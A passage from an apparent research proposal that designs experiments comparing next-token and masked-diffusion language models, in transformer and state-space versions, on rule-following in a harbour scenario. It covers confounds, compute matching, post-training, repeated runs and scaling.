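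This comparison does not fully separate the effect of reading direction from that of the training objective, because the models that did well had also been trained with a masked objective. Ok and Lee have more direct evidence from causal transformers. When they put the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5% with the same weights. Some of that drop may have occurred because the models had never been trained with attention blocked this way.

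In *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025) offer a way to avoid the confound. They shuffle the tokens of a text and label each with its original position and the position of the token to predict next. A transformer with a causal mask then processes the shuffled text in one direction. Its loss, averaged over all possible shuffles, is equivalent to the masked diffusion training loss.

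The same method should work with a one-way state-space model, although Xue and colleagues tested only transformers. Their models learned more slowly than ordinary next-token models. They also predicted less well than masked models that process context in both directions, because their predictions depended on the order in which they processed the context. Averaging predictions over several orders eliminated this difference.

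Adding one-way masked models to the experiment would show whether the objective or the reading direction causes the 24-point effect. The objective would be responsible if these models' gap were also about 15 points, and the reading direction would be responsible if it were about 40.

The models should also predict the answer from the same position. A next-token model predicts it from the position before the answer, while a masked model usually predicts it at the hidden token. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) proves that a masked transformer loses no expressive power if it predicts from one position earlier. Masked training must sometimes hide the answers in the harbour stories too, since Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models could not produce names that training had never hidden.

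### Size, data and compute

Researchers cannot match architectures on every measure at once, so the experiment should compare them once at equal parameter counts and again at equal compute. In *DiffuMamba*, Singh and colleagues halved the expansion of the feed-forward layers to offset the second Mamba layer. The state-space model still had 30% more parameters than the transformer, but it needed 18% less computation per token on texts of about 8,000 tokens.

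Equal data can also mean either that models read the same number of tokens or that they are trained to predict the same number. Wang and colleagues matched the number read, but next-token training computed a loss on every token, while masked training computed a loss on only 18% of them.

Training both models for the same number of steps does not make the comparison neutral either. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two kinds of model using the same data, number of steps, batch size and optimiser, and found that the next-token model learned faster but began to overfit earlier. With 100 million distinct tokens, Prabhudesai and colleagues got the best results from next-token training after 50 passes through the data and from masked training after 500. They used settings originally tuned for next-token models, which they acknowledge may have favoured those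 models slightly.

Researchers should tune each kind of model separately, with the same tuning budget, and save copies throughout training. They could then compare the models at equal compute, and again at equal accuracy on harbour facts that no author disputes. The second comparison is needed because a model that had learned little about the harbour might show a small gap for that reason alone.

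The state-space models also need a memory check, such as a question about who tied the cord. Arda and colleagues showed that state-space models need far more width than transformers to find one item among many. If a state-space model has lost the information about Ines by the time Tom asks for the boat, we can't tell from its answer which rule it learned.

### Adding post-training

In the second stage, researchers would make two copies of every trained model. They would train one on documents explaining the first rule and the reasons for it, followed by example answers. The other would get the same amount of text and practice in answering questions about the harbour, but without the rule. Each copy would keep its pretraining objective.

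The examples would involve only boats, while the test would add carts and sheds that people reserve with the same cords. The test would still include cases where the right answer changes, because a model might just learn to ignore the harbour master.

If post-training decides whether models follow principles, it should shrink the gap in all eight kinds of model, for carts and sheds as well as boats. If the gap persists in some kinds, that would suggest that the architecture or pretraining limits what post-training can do. Testing both before and after post-training matters because, in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the best design after pretraining was not the best after fine-tuning.

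### Repeated runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data can produce different gaps. Suppose that the gap typically varies by 4 points between such runs (its standard deviation), and that researchers train n models of each kind. In the worked example, the standard errors are

average effect: 4/√n  interaction: 8/√n

With one run of each kind, the standard error of attention's 4-point effect would also be 4 points, so the effect could easily be chance. Five runs of each kind would reduce the standard error to 1.8 points, making chance less likely but not ruling it out. The 24-point effect would be clear either way. Even with five runs of each kind, the interaction would have a standard error of 3.6 points, so an estimate of 2 points would not be evidence of an interaction.

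Training each of the eight kinds of model five times means training 40 models, not counting the one-way masked models. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) reports the mean and spread of four runs for each version of a masked diffusion model. Removing one component raised the model's perplexity from 36.4 to 55.2, with spreads of 0.4 and 0.7, so four runs were plenty for an effect of that size. Wang and colleagues trained only one model for each combination, which is understandable for models with billions of parameters but makes small differences hard to interpret.

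### From small models to large ones

Training forty models is practical only if they are small, and their ranking may change with size. In *DiffuMamba*, the transformer had a slightly lower perplexity than the state-space model at 240 million parameters, 32.1 against 33.0, but did worse at 1.3 billion. Xue and colleagues tested models only up to about 350 million parameters and leave open whether their findings hold for much larger ones.

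Small models may also fail to learn either harbour rule, and then both consistency scores would be near 50% and the gap close to zero for every kind of model. Researchers should first confirm that the models can apply a rule to new cases after training on one author's text. They could then run the full experiment at three or more sizes and check whether each effect grows, shrinks or stays the same. A trend would be better evidence about large models than one result at a small size, though it might not hold for models that can reason at length about a rule before answering.

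Converting an existing large model would take less compute than training one from scratch. Wang and colleagues removed the causal mask from a next-token model and continued with masked training. The model learned the new objective 3.3 times as fast as one trained from scratch, because it built on what it had already learned through next-token training on text by many authors. If the converted model still had a gap, that gap might come from the earlier training, so conversion could not replace the experiment from scratch.
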